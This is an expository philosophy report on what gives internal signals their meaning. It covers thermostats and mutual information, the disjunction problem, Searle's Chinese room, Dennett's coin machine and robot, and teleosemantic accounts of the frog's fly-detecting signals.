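# What fixes the meaning of a system's internal signals: its own structure and learning, or the purpose given by a designer or by evolution

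## What does it take for an internal signal to mean something?

An internal signal is a state inside a system that varies and affects what the system does next. Examples include the firing of a neuron, the activation of a unit in an artificial neural network, and the voltage on a wire in a heating controller. Biologists and engineers routinely treat such states as being about something. For example, they treat the activity of a cell in a frog's visual system as being about a fly, and a network's activation as being about a square on a game board. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and most physical things lack it. As Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality*, an iceberg isn't about anything, although a belief can be about icebergs.

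A signal's meaning, which philosophers also call its content, is what the signal is about or what it presents as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two things a theory of meaning has to explain: why a state has any meaning at all, and why it has one particular meaning rather than another. Most of the debate has been about the second, and a very simple device can show why it is hard to explain.

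### A thermostat and a match

Many wall thermostats use a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes and so switches the heating on or off (EBSCO, *Thermostats and mathematics*). Suppose one such thermostat is wired to a boiler. When the strip reaches 20°C, the signal on the wire goes high and the boiler shuts down. Almost anyone would say the high signal means that the room is warm.

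Suppose someone holds a lit match near the thermostat's sensor in a cold room. The strip bends, the signal goes high, the boiler shuts down and the room gets colder. It is natural to call this misrepresentation, because the signal means that the room is warm and the room is cold. But every part of the thermostat behaved as its physics requires, so what makes that description correct?

### Why correlation is not enough

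One answer is that the signal means the room is warm simply because it usually occurs when the room is warm. Older theories instead explained meaning by resemblance, as with a picture. But resemblance is mutual, whereas the word "dog" means dogs and dogs do not mean the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the modern work on causal theories. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy played the right part in causing it. Since Stampe's paper, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular approach has used notions of physical correlation similar to those of information theory.

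Information theory measures correlation by mutual information: how much, on average, learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. For the signal S (high or low) and the room R (warm or cold) the formula is

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) · log₂ [ p(s,r) / ( p(s) · p(r) ) ]

where p(s,r) is how often a given pair of states occurs together and the sum runs over all four pairs. If signal and room had nothing to do with each other, p(s,r) would equal p(s) · p(r) for every pair, every logarithm would be zero, and so would the total.

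Suppose someone checks the thermostat on 100 occasions. The room is warm and the signal is high on 50 of them, and the room is cold and the signal is low on 45. On the other 5, the room is cold but the signal is high because a match is burning near the sensor. The mutual information between the signal and the room's temperature (warm or cold) is about 0.76 bits. Without the matches, the signal would have been low on those 5 occasions too, and the mutual information would have been exactly 1 bit.

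Swapping S and R in the formula doesn't change the result. The room therefore carries exactly as much information about the signal as the signal carries about the room, though nobody thinks that a warm room means that a wire's voltage is high. The formula also doesn't distinguish true signals from false ones. If the thermostat were rewired to reverse its high and low signals, the result would still be 0.76 bits. The five occasions with the match do lower the figure, but only by weakening the correlation, as static on the line would, and nothing in the calculation marks them as false.

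### The disjunction problem

The problem gets worse because the signal correlates better with the condition "the room is warm or a match is near the sensor" than with a warm room alone. That condition held on 55 of the 100 occasions, the same 55 on which the signal was high. The mutual information between the two is about 0.99 bits, which is all the information the signal carries. So if a signal means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "warm room or nearby match", and it was true on the five occasions with the match. On this view the signal can never be wrong, because any new cause that sends it high becomes part of what it means.

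Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B") and trace it to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). In the usual example, a person sees a fox in bad light and thinks "dog". If thoughts of that type mean whatever causes them, this one means "dog or fox" and the person has made no mistake.

The same difficulty arises for Fred Dretske, who did most to bring information into the theory of meaning and who worked with single events rather than correlations measured in bits. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and its probability, given the state, is one. This is what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, so natural meaning cannot be false. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, applies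 this definition to an alcohol thermometer. A column 3.5 centimetres high ought to mean 10°C. But alcohol may have leaked through a small hole in the glass, and then the same height can occur at 12°C. Strictly, the height guarantees only that one of many conditions holds: no hole and 10°C, or a hole of one size and 10.5°C, or a hole of another size and 11°C, and so on through everything else that could interfere.

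Ryder objects that two obvious repairs both seem to require knowing the signal's meaning in advance. The first is to relax the guarantee, so that a signal means whatever is most probable given that it occurs. Matches are rare, so this might exclude them. But "the room is warm or a match is near the sensor" can never be less probable than "the room is warm", so a theorist who wants to exclude it has to say why. Lowering the required probability until the right answer appears is cheating, because the theorist must already know the right answer. The second repair is to consider only normal conditions and count matches as abnormal. But which conditions count as normal seems to depend on what the signal is already taken to mean. Good light is normal for recognising a tuba, but it prevents us from recognising a star. In a device sold as a flame detector, a match near the sensor would be the normal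 case.

Correlation also leaves open how specific a signal's meaning is, since a signal that guarantees a temperature of at least 20°C also guarantees one of at least 15°C. Nor does it settle which cause the signal is about. The room affects the signal through the air touching the sensor, the temperature of the strip and the strip's bend, and the signal correlates more tightly with these than with the room. If it means "the air at the sensor is at 20°C", then the match causes no error, because the air at the sensor really is that hot. This ambiguity arose in a building at the University of California, Davis. UC Davis' *An Unideal Spot For a Thermostat* describes a hallway thermostat that controlled the heating and cooling of seven offices, whose occupants complained of the cold. The thermostat may have measured the hallway's temperature accurately, but it was a poor guide to the temperature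 of the offices.

Something outside a signal's meaning can cause the signal without any mistake being made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs without believing anything false. A theory still has to explain why "dog" does not mean "dog or question about Fido". It has to separate the causes that fix a signal's meaning from all the others, and explaining error is the best-known part of that task.

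Philosophers disagree about whether attempts to explain what gives internal signals their meaning have failed. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post by Gualtiero, defends the theories of the 1980s as real progress against colleagues who thought them a failure. One of those colleagues, Frances Egan, replied that minor changes to the theories would not help. Another commenter, Eric Thomson, seems right that correlation may well be necessary for meaning, but that nobody ever thought it sufficient, since they would then have had to accept that thermostats think.

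### Where a standard of correctness could come from

Correlation doesn't provide a standard for sorting the occasions when the signal goes high into correct and incorrect ones. Many philosophers hold that a state that could not be incorrect would not represent anything, so misrepresentation has become the usual test for theories of meaning. To pass, a theory must also place the errors correctly. Ryder imagines a theory on which every mental state means that Bozo is a clown. This theory permits any amount of error, but in absurd places. A good theory has to count the signal's response to the match as an error and its response to the warm room as a success, without assuming at the start that the signal means "warm room".

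The householder might supply the standard. She takes the high signal to be about the room, and her interpretation selects one item from the long disjunction. This is plausible for thermostats, but as a general theory it leads to a regress. Her interpretation is itself a meaningful state, and if that state gets its meaning from a further interpretation, the explanation never ends.

The standard might instead come from the engineer who designed the thermostat to heat rooms. Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland make a similar point about a vending machine's coin detector, which worthless metal slugs can also set off. They say that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a detector of coins rather than of coins-or-slugs. Dennett and John Searle have argued for decades over whether the same is true of human minds. Appealing to the designer's intentions also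 explains one meaning by another, because intentions are themselves about things.

Much of the appeal of basing meaning on natural selection is that selection has no intentions. A warmth-sensing cell's selected-effect function is an effect of its ancestral cells that explains why cells of that kind were selected and kept. The cell can fail to perform this function. Theories that base meaning on functions, usually of this sort, are called teleosemantic. Learning offers a similar standard on a shorter timescale. If a thermostat adjusted its own settings over a winter and kept those that held the room's temperature steady, the history of which settings it kept and why might fix what its signal means. Dretske came to think that a history of learning is what turns mere indication into meaning, at least for states whose meaning explains behaviour.

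All of these depend on the thermostat's users, its maker or its past. The remaining candidate is its present structure, meaning the wiring, the current settings, and the relations that now hold between the signal and the world. The signal is part of a loop that keeps the room near 20°C, and perhaps that role is enough to make it about the room. Fodor's own solution, as *Naturalizing Semantics* describes it, is of this kind because it relies on present causal dependencies, whereas Dretske's relies on how the functions arose. Failure is hard to explain this way. If a part's function is just what it is now disposed to do, a broken part that has lost the disposition has also lost the function, so it cannot count as malfunctioning.

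Many philosophers favour consciousness as another source of meaning. Papineau (2016) rejects this view in *Teleosemantics* because the same conscious properties could have gone with different meanings or with none. Consciousness would also fail to explain the meaning of signals in a thermostat or in much of the brain.

### Original, intrinsic and derived meaning

A thing has derived meaning when its meaning comes from other meaningful states. The percent sign and a red octagon at a road junction both have derived meaning, by convention. Original meaning does not come from any other meaningful state. The regress that began with the householder is the standard argument that some states must have original meaning: if all meaning were derived, there would be no meaning to derive it from.

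A signal has intrinsic meaning if its meaning does not depend on anyone interpreting it. Writers often treat "original" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes list both as names for underived meaning. Van Moer (2006) complains about this confusion and adds that the literature contains no strict definition of "intrinsic". In this report, "original" concerns where a signal's meaning came from, and "intrinsic" concerns whether that meaning depends on interpretation. A reader's comment under Abram Demski's essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* draws the same distinction.

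The two can come apart. Suppose that the engineer's intention does settle what the thermostat's signal means, and that the thermostat keeps running in a house whose owners have left for good. Nobody reads the signal. Its meaning is derived, because it came from the engineer, and yet it is intrinsic, because it needs no interpreter. (Anyone who counts the engineer's intention as a standing interpretation will reject the example.)

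Papineau gives an example that is close to the reverse. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and he holds that the eagle call means "eagle" because it prompts hearers to look up, which is appropriate behaviour when the predator is an eagle. He is willing to call this response an interpretation, but it is an action, not a further thought. On this account the call's meaning is original, because it doesn't come from any other meaningful state, but if looking up counts as interpreting, it isn't intrinsic, because it depends on interpreters.

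### Two disputes

The first dispute is over which of the candidates fixes a signal's meaning, and whether the answer is the same for every signal. The designer seems the obvious source of meaning for the thermostat's signals, but a frog has no designer, and the designer of a trained neural network never chose what most of the network's internal signals would respond to.

The second dispute concerns purpose-relative meaning, which is what a signal means given a goal it serves. Suppose a thermostat records how fast the temperature at its sensor climbs. A match heats the sensor in seconds, while a boiler may need half an hour to warm the room. A program that grouped the records by similarity could well separate fast rises from slow ones without any information about what thermostats are for. But one could also group the same records by hour of the day or day of the week, and speed matters here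 because somebody wants a warm room. A pattern is useful if detecting it helps to predict or to act. If usefulness already depends on a goal, then the purpose is involved in finding a useful pattern, and it is unclear what a separate step of assigning meaning would add.

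## Do designers decide what a machine's signals mean?

The engineer who designed a thermostat is the obvious source of its signals' meaning. Many philosophers would go further and say that all the meaning in any machine comes from people's purposes.

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a simpler case than a machine's signals, a hammer that its owner starts to use only as a doorstop. They ask whether it has a new function and whether it is still for pounding nails. Steve thinks most philosophers would find no deep fact here, because the answer depends on what people intend. He contrasts the hammer with systems that have a function "for themselves", meaning that they benefit when the function is performed, as an animal does when its heart pumps. Ramana thinks instead that something about the hammer's own arrangement of matter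 gives it the function of pounding nails, and that it always had the doorstop function too. But a hammer that holds doors open badly isn't a defective hammer, and a list of the jobs it could do doesn't explain why.

### Searle's argument about computers

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that computers are like the hammer. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

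Searle imagines doing such a program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching some shapes with others. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the shapes he passes back to them answers. They can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He has done everything the program does, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argues that a computer that prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals?" has only symbols, and that any meaning they appear to have is "solely in the minds" of its programmers and users. In his view, we say that thermostats perceive changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

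Some critics answered that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that some of the man's symbols would then come from the camera, but the man would not know this and still would not know what they meant.

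Searle's Chinese room shows that the man inside doesn't know what the symbols mean. It is less clear that the symbols mean nothing, since the firing of a cell in a frog's visual system may mean something even though the cell doesn't know what. Searle makes the stronger claim that the computer's symbols have no interpretation for the computer at all, but his evidence is about what the man knows. This difference matters most when the computer is inside a robot, where a camera causes the signals and the signals move a limb, because many theories use connections of this kind to explain meaning.

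Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, criticises the argument on the grounds that a finite rulebook can't list the answers to the infinitely many arithmetic questions one can ask in Chinese. The book must contain methods that also work for questions its author never considered, and it works without the author's help. This is a good point about what the book can do, but it doesn't give the symbols original meaning, since the thermostat in the abandoned house also works without its engineer. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for separate work and limits the account to domains where someone can specify which outputs are correct, but the dispute is about where that standard comes from.

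Keshet (2026) defends Searle's view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that large language models learn statistical relations among words and have only derived intentionality. He compares them with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If the reading is wrong, he says, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. But calling this a malfunction also requires a standard, which here comes from what people want the thermometer to do.

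### The coin machine that moved to Panama

Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) gives an example of how such a standard can change. An American soft-drink machine contains a "two-bitser", his name for a device that accepts US quarters ("two bits" is slang for 25 cents). A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, though it sometimes rejects a genuine one. Slugs can also put it into Q, as with the coin detector that he and Haugeland described.

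Dennett then moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. On Dennett's account, the move changes what counts as an error for the machine, even though nothing inside it changes.

| Situation | Correct acceptances | Errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
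| In the United States | US quarters | Slugs and quarter-balboas | Designers, builders, owners and users |
| In Panama, where a drinks company chose it to accept quarter-balboas | Quarter-balboas, from the first coin | Slugs and US quarters | The company |
| In Panama by accident, at the first coin | None | None | Nobody yet |
| In Panama by accident, after local people put it to use | Quarter-balboas | Slugs and US quarters | The new owners |

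Dennett also imagines that the machine has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service and isn't reset for the move. He thinks this record of past quarters makes no difference. If the company chose the machine to accept quarter-balboas, it is correct when it accepts the first one.

The case where the device arrives by accident is harder. Dennett says that its first acceptance would mean nothing. One could equally say that the device keeps its old purpose until somebody gives it a new one, so it has mistaken a balboa for a quarter. It is hard to believe that some hidden fact about the device decides between these views. If its meaning comes only from people's purposes, we should expect no such fact when nobody has a relevant purpose.

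### Dennett's parity argument

When Dennett proposed discussing a machine like this, Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artifacts. Dennett's opponents can accept everything in the table, since they think people are different. Suppose someone moves Jones, who knows about horses, to a planet that has only "schmorses", which look almost exactly like horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents hold that there is a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the coin machine.

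To argue for this, he imagines that you want to see the 25th century. You plan to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and you build a giant robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, and compete or cooperate with other robots on similar missions. Because you will be asleep, it has to form its own plans and subsidiary goals, some of which may go against your interests.

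1. The robot is an artifact that you designed to serve your ends. However sophisticated it is, its states have only derived meaning.
2. Natural selection designed us. On Richard Dawkins's picture, which Dennett borrows, our bodies are survival machines for our genes.
3. There is no relevant difference between the robot's relation to you and our relation to the process that designed us.
4. Therefore our states have only derived meaning too.

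Evolution left no record of what each part of an animal is for. Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports two accounts of a part's function equally well, there is no fact about which is right, and so no fact about which meaning the part's signals have. He applies this conclusion to our own thoughts too.

### Is natural selection a designer?

The obvious reply is that the robot's designer has intentions and natural selection doesn't. The designer thought about energy and danger, and the robot's states might inherit their meaning from those thoughts. Selection has no thoughts to pass on, so if it gives our signals meaning, that meaning is original.

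Dennett agrees that nothing in natural selection represents anything. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* argues that a process can produce excellent designs without understanding how to make them. He thinks such a process stops the regress of derived meanings, and that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. Part of the dispute is therefore verbal, because both sides can agree that our signals get their meaning from a process without thoughts, yet disagree about whether to call that meaning "derived". Whether the process gives each signal one definite meaning is still a substantive question. Selection might leave it undecided whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark thing", just as the accidental move leaves the meaning of Q undecided.

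Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), find four conclusions in Dennett's writing: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that the two kinds are not distinct, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The conclusions are also inconsistent, because someone who rejects the distinction can't also say that humans have only derived intentionality.

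The premise about the robot is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that by 2300 the robot has an internal state that tracks one particular rival. You never thought about that rival, so the state can't have copied its meaning from one of your thoughts. You gave the robot only a general purpose, so something else must connect the state to that rival. Some of Dennett's opponents would reject the premise. Fred Dretske told him that an artifact couldn't have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it through learning.

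Searle rejects the premise for a different reason. He allows that an artifact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and denies only that running a program is enough. He argues that intentionality is a biological product, like milk, so it doesn't matter who or what designed the brain. This avoids the parity argument, but Searle assumes that brains have the necessary powers and doesn't explain how those powers make a state mean "horse" rather than "schmorse".

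Searle also denies that natural selection gives anything a function. He argues that Darwin removed purpose from nature, and that we say hearts are for pumping blood because we value life. If we most valued glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014), he says that the consciousness that creates observer-dependent facts does not itself depend on observers.

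Weber (2017), in *How objective are biological functions?*, replies that a statement about function is incomplete until it names a goal. "The heart's function is to pump blood" is neither true nor false until we specify the type of system and a goal such as survival. This seems right, and the completed statement doesn't require anyone to value survival. But it doesn't explain why survival, rather than thumping, should be the goal that fixes what an animal's signals mean.

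### What a label adds

Designers also name the parts of their machines, and it is easy to mistake a name for an explanation. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned fellow AI researchers that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. He advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

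*Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that links the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND to record that happiness is a state of mind. If someone renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge. But consistent renaming doesn't change what the program does, so the English words help only the human reader. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

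Some labels are used more carefully than this. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reviews programs that keep records of their own processing. One of them, Metacat, looks for analogies and uses the label "snag" for an idea that did not work out. The review classes "snag" as a label borrowed from human psychology, but notes that such labels can have precise technical definitions. When a label has one, someone can check whether a state fits it, and the result would be the same if the label were an arbitrary code such as G0034.

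Designers do more than choose names, so McDermott's warning doesn't refute the view that they decide what signals mean. The coin machine's engineers selected its parts so that it would accept quarters and reject most slugs. Nobody would think that they could have made a quarter detector just by labeling a box of gravel.

### When the label and the use diverge

Suppose that a programmer writes the software for a heating controller and accidentally swaps the names of two variables, ROOM_WARM and BOILER_ON. The program now sets BOILER_ON from the temperature sensor, and shuts down the boiler when that variable is high. The house stays at 20°C. Anyone who repaired the program would say that BOILER_ON really carries information about the room, and would correct the name and leave the rest alone. The programmer would surely agree, because she wanted a warm house and the variable is helping to provide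 one. (In a trained neural network there is usually no name to correct, since nobody labelled most of its internal states.)

A designer's purpose can also differ from how the finished thing is used. Dennett imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch but makes something useless as a watch and superb as a paperweight. He doesn't think the maker's intention settles what it is for, and he thinks we often learn more about a thing's function from what it does well than from the history of its design. Similarly, the American engineers might still insist that their device was for quarters, but a Panamanian owner who uses it for balboas has no reason to treat a balboa as a slug.

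But use can't entirely replace purpose. When someone inserts a slug, the machine goes into Q and releases a drink, as it does for a real coin. If Q meant whatever leads the machine to release a drink, accepting a slug wouldn't be an error. It is an error because the owner wanted payment and has lost the price of a drink. The machine itself would be no worse off if it always accepted slugs, but a frog that kept swallowing lead pellets instead of flies would starve, and it has no owner or designer whose purposes could make the pellets a mistake.

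## How could natural selection give a signal its meaning?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. It would be failing if it thumped without pumping, but not if it pumped well in silence. Searle thinks this difference reflects what people value. Teleosemantics needs another explanation, because a function that depended on people's values would start the regress again.

### What a heart is for

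Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. Pumping carried oxygen and nutrients around the body, so animals whose hearts pumped better tended to leave more offspring, which inherited the genes for such hearts. The noise didn't affect how many offspring an animal had. Pumping, unlike the noise, therefore helps explain why animals have hearts today, so it is the heart's selected-effect function. The philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the effect must have helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the part.

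A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what this one can do now. This allows for malfunction, and it also gives a reason for measuring hearts by their pumping, which Weber's account did not. Someone could choose thumping as a goal, but thumping wouldn't explain why there are hearts. (The price is that a perfect copy of a frog that came together by chance this morning would have no functions, and so no meaningful signals.)

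The selection that gives a part its function has to be fairly recent. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flying, but a penguin's flippers aren't defective wings, so some philosophers count only the selection that has lately maintained a part. A part can also have a function without anything good happening when it performs it. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping its host's gut, whether or not anyone wants them to succeed.

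### From functions to meanings

Papineau gives a short recipe for getting from functions to meanings. It applies to the vervet monkeys' eagle call as follows.

1. A producer makes a signal, R, and a consumer responds to it with some behaviour, B. Here one monkey calls and the others look up.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end, E. Looking up helped earlier monkeys to survive.
3. Some condition, C, ensures that B achieves E. Looking up helps a monkey to survive when there is an eagle.
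4. The producer therefore has the function of making R when C holds.
5. R means that C holds, and is false if it occurs when C does not hold.

The same recipe works when the producer and consumer are parts of one brain, such as the visual system and the system that controls movement. None of its steps requires anyone to have thoughts or intentions.

Unlike correlation, this recipe allows a signal to be false, even nearly all the time. Suppose looking up uses one unit of a monkey's energy, and failing to notice an eagle does as much harm as losing 500 units. Looking up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is greater than 1 in 500. If monkeys called when the chance was just above that, almost 499 calls in 500 would be false alarms, set off by clouds and aeroplanes. The call would correlate far better with "something moving overhead" than with eagles, but it would still mean "eagle",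 because the false alarms only wasted effort and so don't help explain why monkeys still make the call and respond to it. Papineau compares this with sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that natural selection depends on success, not truth, and that false beliefs sometimes succeed. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. He replies that the monkey's belief that the stream had water didn't do its job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect's camouflage doesn't do its job if it delights a child whose laughter scares off a bird.

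Inflated beliefs about one's own social standing are a harder case, because they may keep people enterprising by being false. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, keeping people enterprising and guiding them towards whatever they want, and that its meaning depends only on the second. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize needs a true belief about her popularity. This seems right about the contest, but a critic could still ask why the second function should fix the meaning when selection favoured the first one too.

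### What the frog's eye responds to

Philosophers have mostly tested the recipe on frogs, because of some famous experiments. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They placed the frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over the inner surface.

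A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to know how much of this selectiveness was already present in the eye. They found four main types of fibre, each sensitive to a different pattern of light. The type that has most interested philosophers, which Lettvin and colleagues called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with curved or pointed edges. A fibre of this type responded well to a dark square slightly wider than the area it covered when the square came in corner first, but not when it came in edge first. It also didn't respond when the general lighting was turned up or down.

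In one test, they used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. They waved it about seven inches from the eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across it, the fibre responded strongly. They then fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, and the response disappeared.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", though many of their tests used a plain black disk. The experiments show what makes the fibres fire, and both a bug and a disk can do that.

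### Food, insect or small dark thing?

Philosophers usually simplify the frog. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives a clear version with eight stages:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view.
2. It casts an image on the retina.
3. The nervous system produces a signal, X.
4. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog swallows it.
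7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
8. The frog digests it, and is more likely to survive and breed.

Defenders of teleosemantics can agree that selection favoured the frog's fly-catching mechanism because it got the frog food often enough. They disagree about which part of that process the frog's internal signal, X, represents.

Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, thinks a signal's meaning depends mainly on its consumer, the system that uses it, which here is the system that catches prey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her theory, X's meaning is what X had to correspond to on past occasions for such systems to succeed, in the usual way, at what they were selected for. They were selected for providing frogs with food, which they could do only if there was food where the tongue was going. So X means that there is frog food at that place at that time.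 If a lead pellet causes X, then X is false, even though the frog's eye and tongue are working perfectly.

Millikan also requires a systematic mapping between signals and conditions. The honeybee's dance is a richer example of this than the frog's signal, because the direction and length of part of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Successful frogs needed gravity and oxygen as well as food, but some of her interpreters exclude gravity and oxygen from the signal's meaning because they are present whether or not the signal occurs.

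On Neander's theory, a sensory signal's meaning depends on the system that produces it. The signal means whatever that system has the function of responding to, where responding to something means being caused by it to do something. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The signal X therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, and it is true when a pellet goes past. It can still be false, as when frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

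The visual system also responds to the light that reaches the retina, so Neander needs to explain why X isn't about the light. She points out that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a way of responding to the moving object, and not the other way round.

Papineau's original theory starts from desires. A desire is for whatever result it has the function of producing, and a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire it serves. Suppose that a woman wants food, and one of her beliefs sends her to the fridge. That belief means that there is food in the fridge, because that is when going there will get her what she wants. (She also has to be right about where the fridge is, so Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and works out what each belief means by comparing the sets that contain it.)

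Frogs don't seem to have desires. Papineau cites evidence that separate channels of visual information guide a frog's snapping, obstacle avoidance and jumps away from looming threats, and that brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities without the others. So for frogs he relies on what he calls specific functions, an idea he takes from Neander. A heart helps circulate oxygen by pumping blood. But if oxygen doesn't circulate because the lungs have failed, the heart isn't malfunctioning, so its specific function is only to pump blood. Similarly, the prey-catching system isn't malfunctioning if the frog catches an insect but can't swallow or digest it. Its specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal X means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

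| What causes X | "Food" (Millikan) | "Flying insect" (Papineau) | "Small, dark and moving" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | True | True | True |
| A small dark bit of meat on a string | True | False | True |
| A moving lead pellet | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand, if the frog has a damaged thalamus | False | False | False |

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a bit of dangled meat fools a frog, but on Millikan's theory the frog's signal is correct, because meat would feed the frog. Papineau's reading of the signal as "flying insect" looks too narrow, since frogs also leap at things like worms. If worms fed earlier frogs, his argument seems to support something more like "prey within reach".

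Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show what he thinks is wrong with theories like Millikan's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only for that reason. On Neander's theory, the brain state means "red". On Millikan's, it means something like "no snorf here", a result she accepts even though the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

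Papineau thinks we are reading too much into the story. If the kimu also used their colour vision to find apples and avoid blood, the conditions for success in all these activities might well make the state mean "red". If the state only ever sends them uphill, "no snorf here" is a less absurd reading. This is a good reply, and it suggests that a signal's meaning becomes more definite as the animal uses the signal for more purposes.

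### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor imagines a habitat where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. If one frog there had a mechanism for detecting flies and another had a mechanism for detecting small, dark, moving things, both would snap at the same objects and leave the same number of offspring, so selection couldn't favour either mechanism. We can describe any real frog's detector either way. If the meaning of its signal depends on which description we choose, then the meaning depends on us, and selection hasn't supplied it.

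In reality, some of the small, dark, moving things in a frog's habitat will be drifting seeds, but the difficulty remains, as another of Neander's examples shows. In a population of antelope, selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelope take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture and become healthier. All of these effects helped the new form to spread, so each seems to be its function. Similarly, a frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog to catch them and so to feed itself.

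Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes two problems. One is which stage of the causal chain a signal is about, for example the fly or the pattern of light it casts on the retina. The other is which of the fly's properties the signal is about, since the fly is small, nutritious and free of poison.

Dretske noticed the problem about stages when considering certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that are attracted to magnetic north, which steers the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria then seem to be mistaken about where the oxygen is, but if the magnets' only function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly and the bacteria made no mistake.

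### Does the frog's signal have only one meaning?

Millikan answers Fodor that a fly's darkness never nourished a frog. Someone could object that darkness still helps explain the frogs' success, since most small dark things in the right place are flies. In the 2020s, Millikan responded that this explanation is statistical, while her theory concerns what caused the success. She also thinks that critics confuse malfunction with failure. When a frog's tongue catches a pellet, nothing in the frog has malfunctioned, but the frog has failed to get what it needed.

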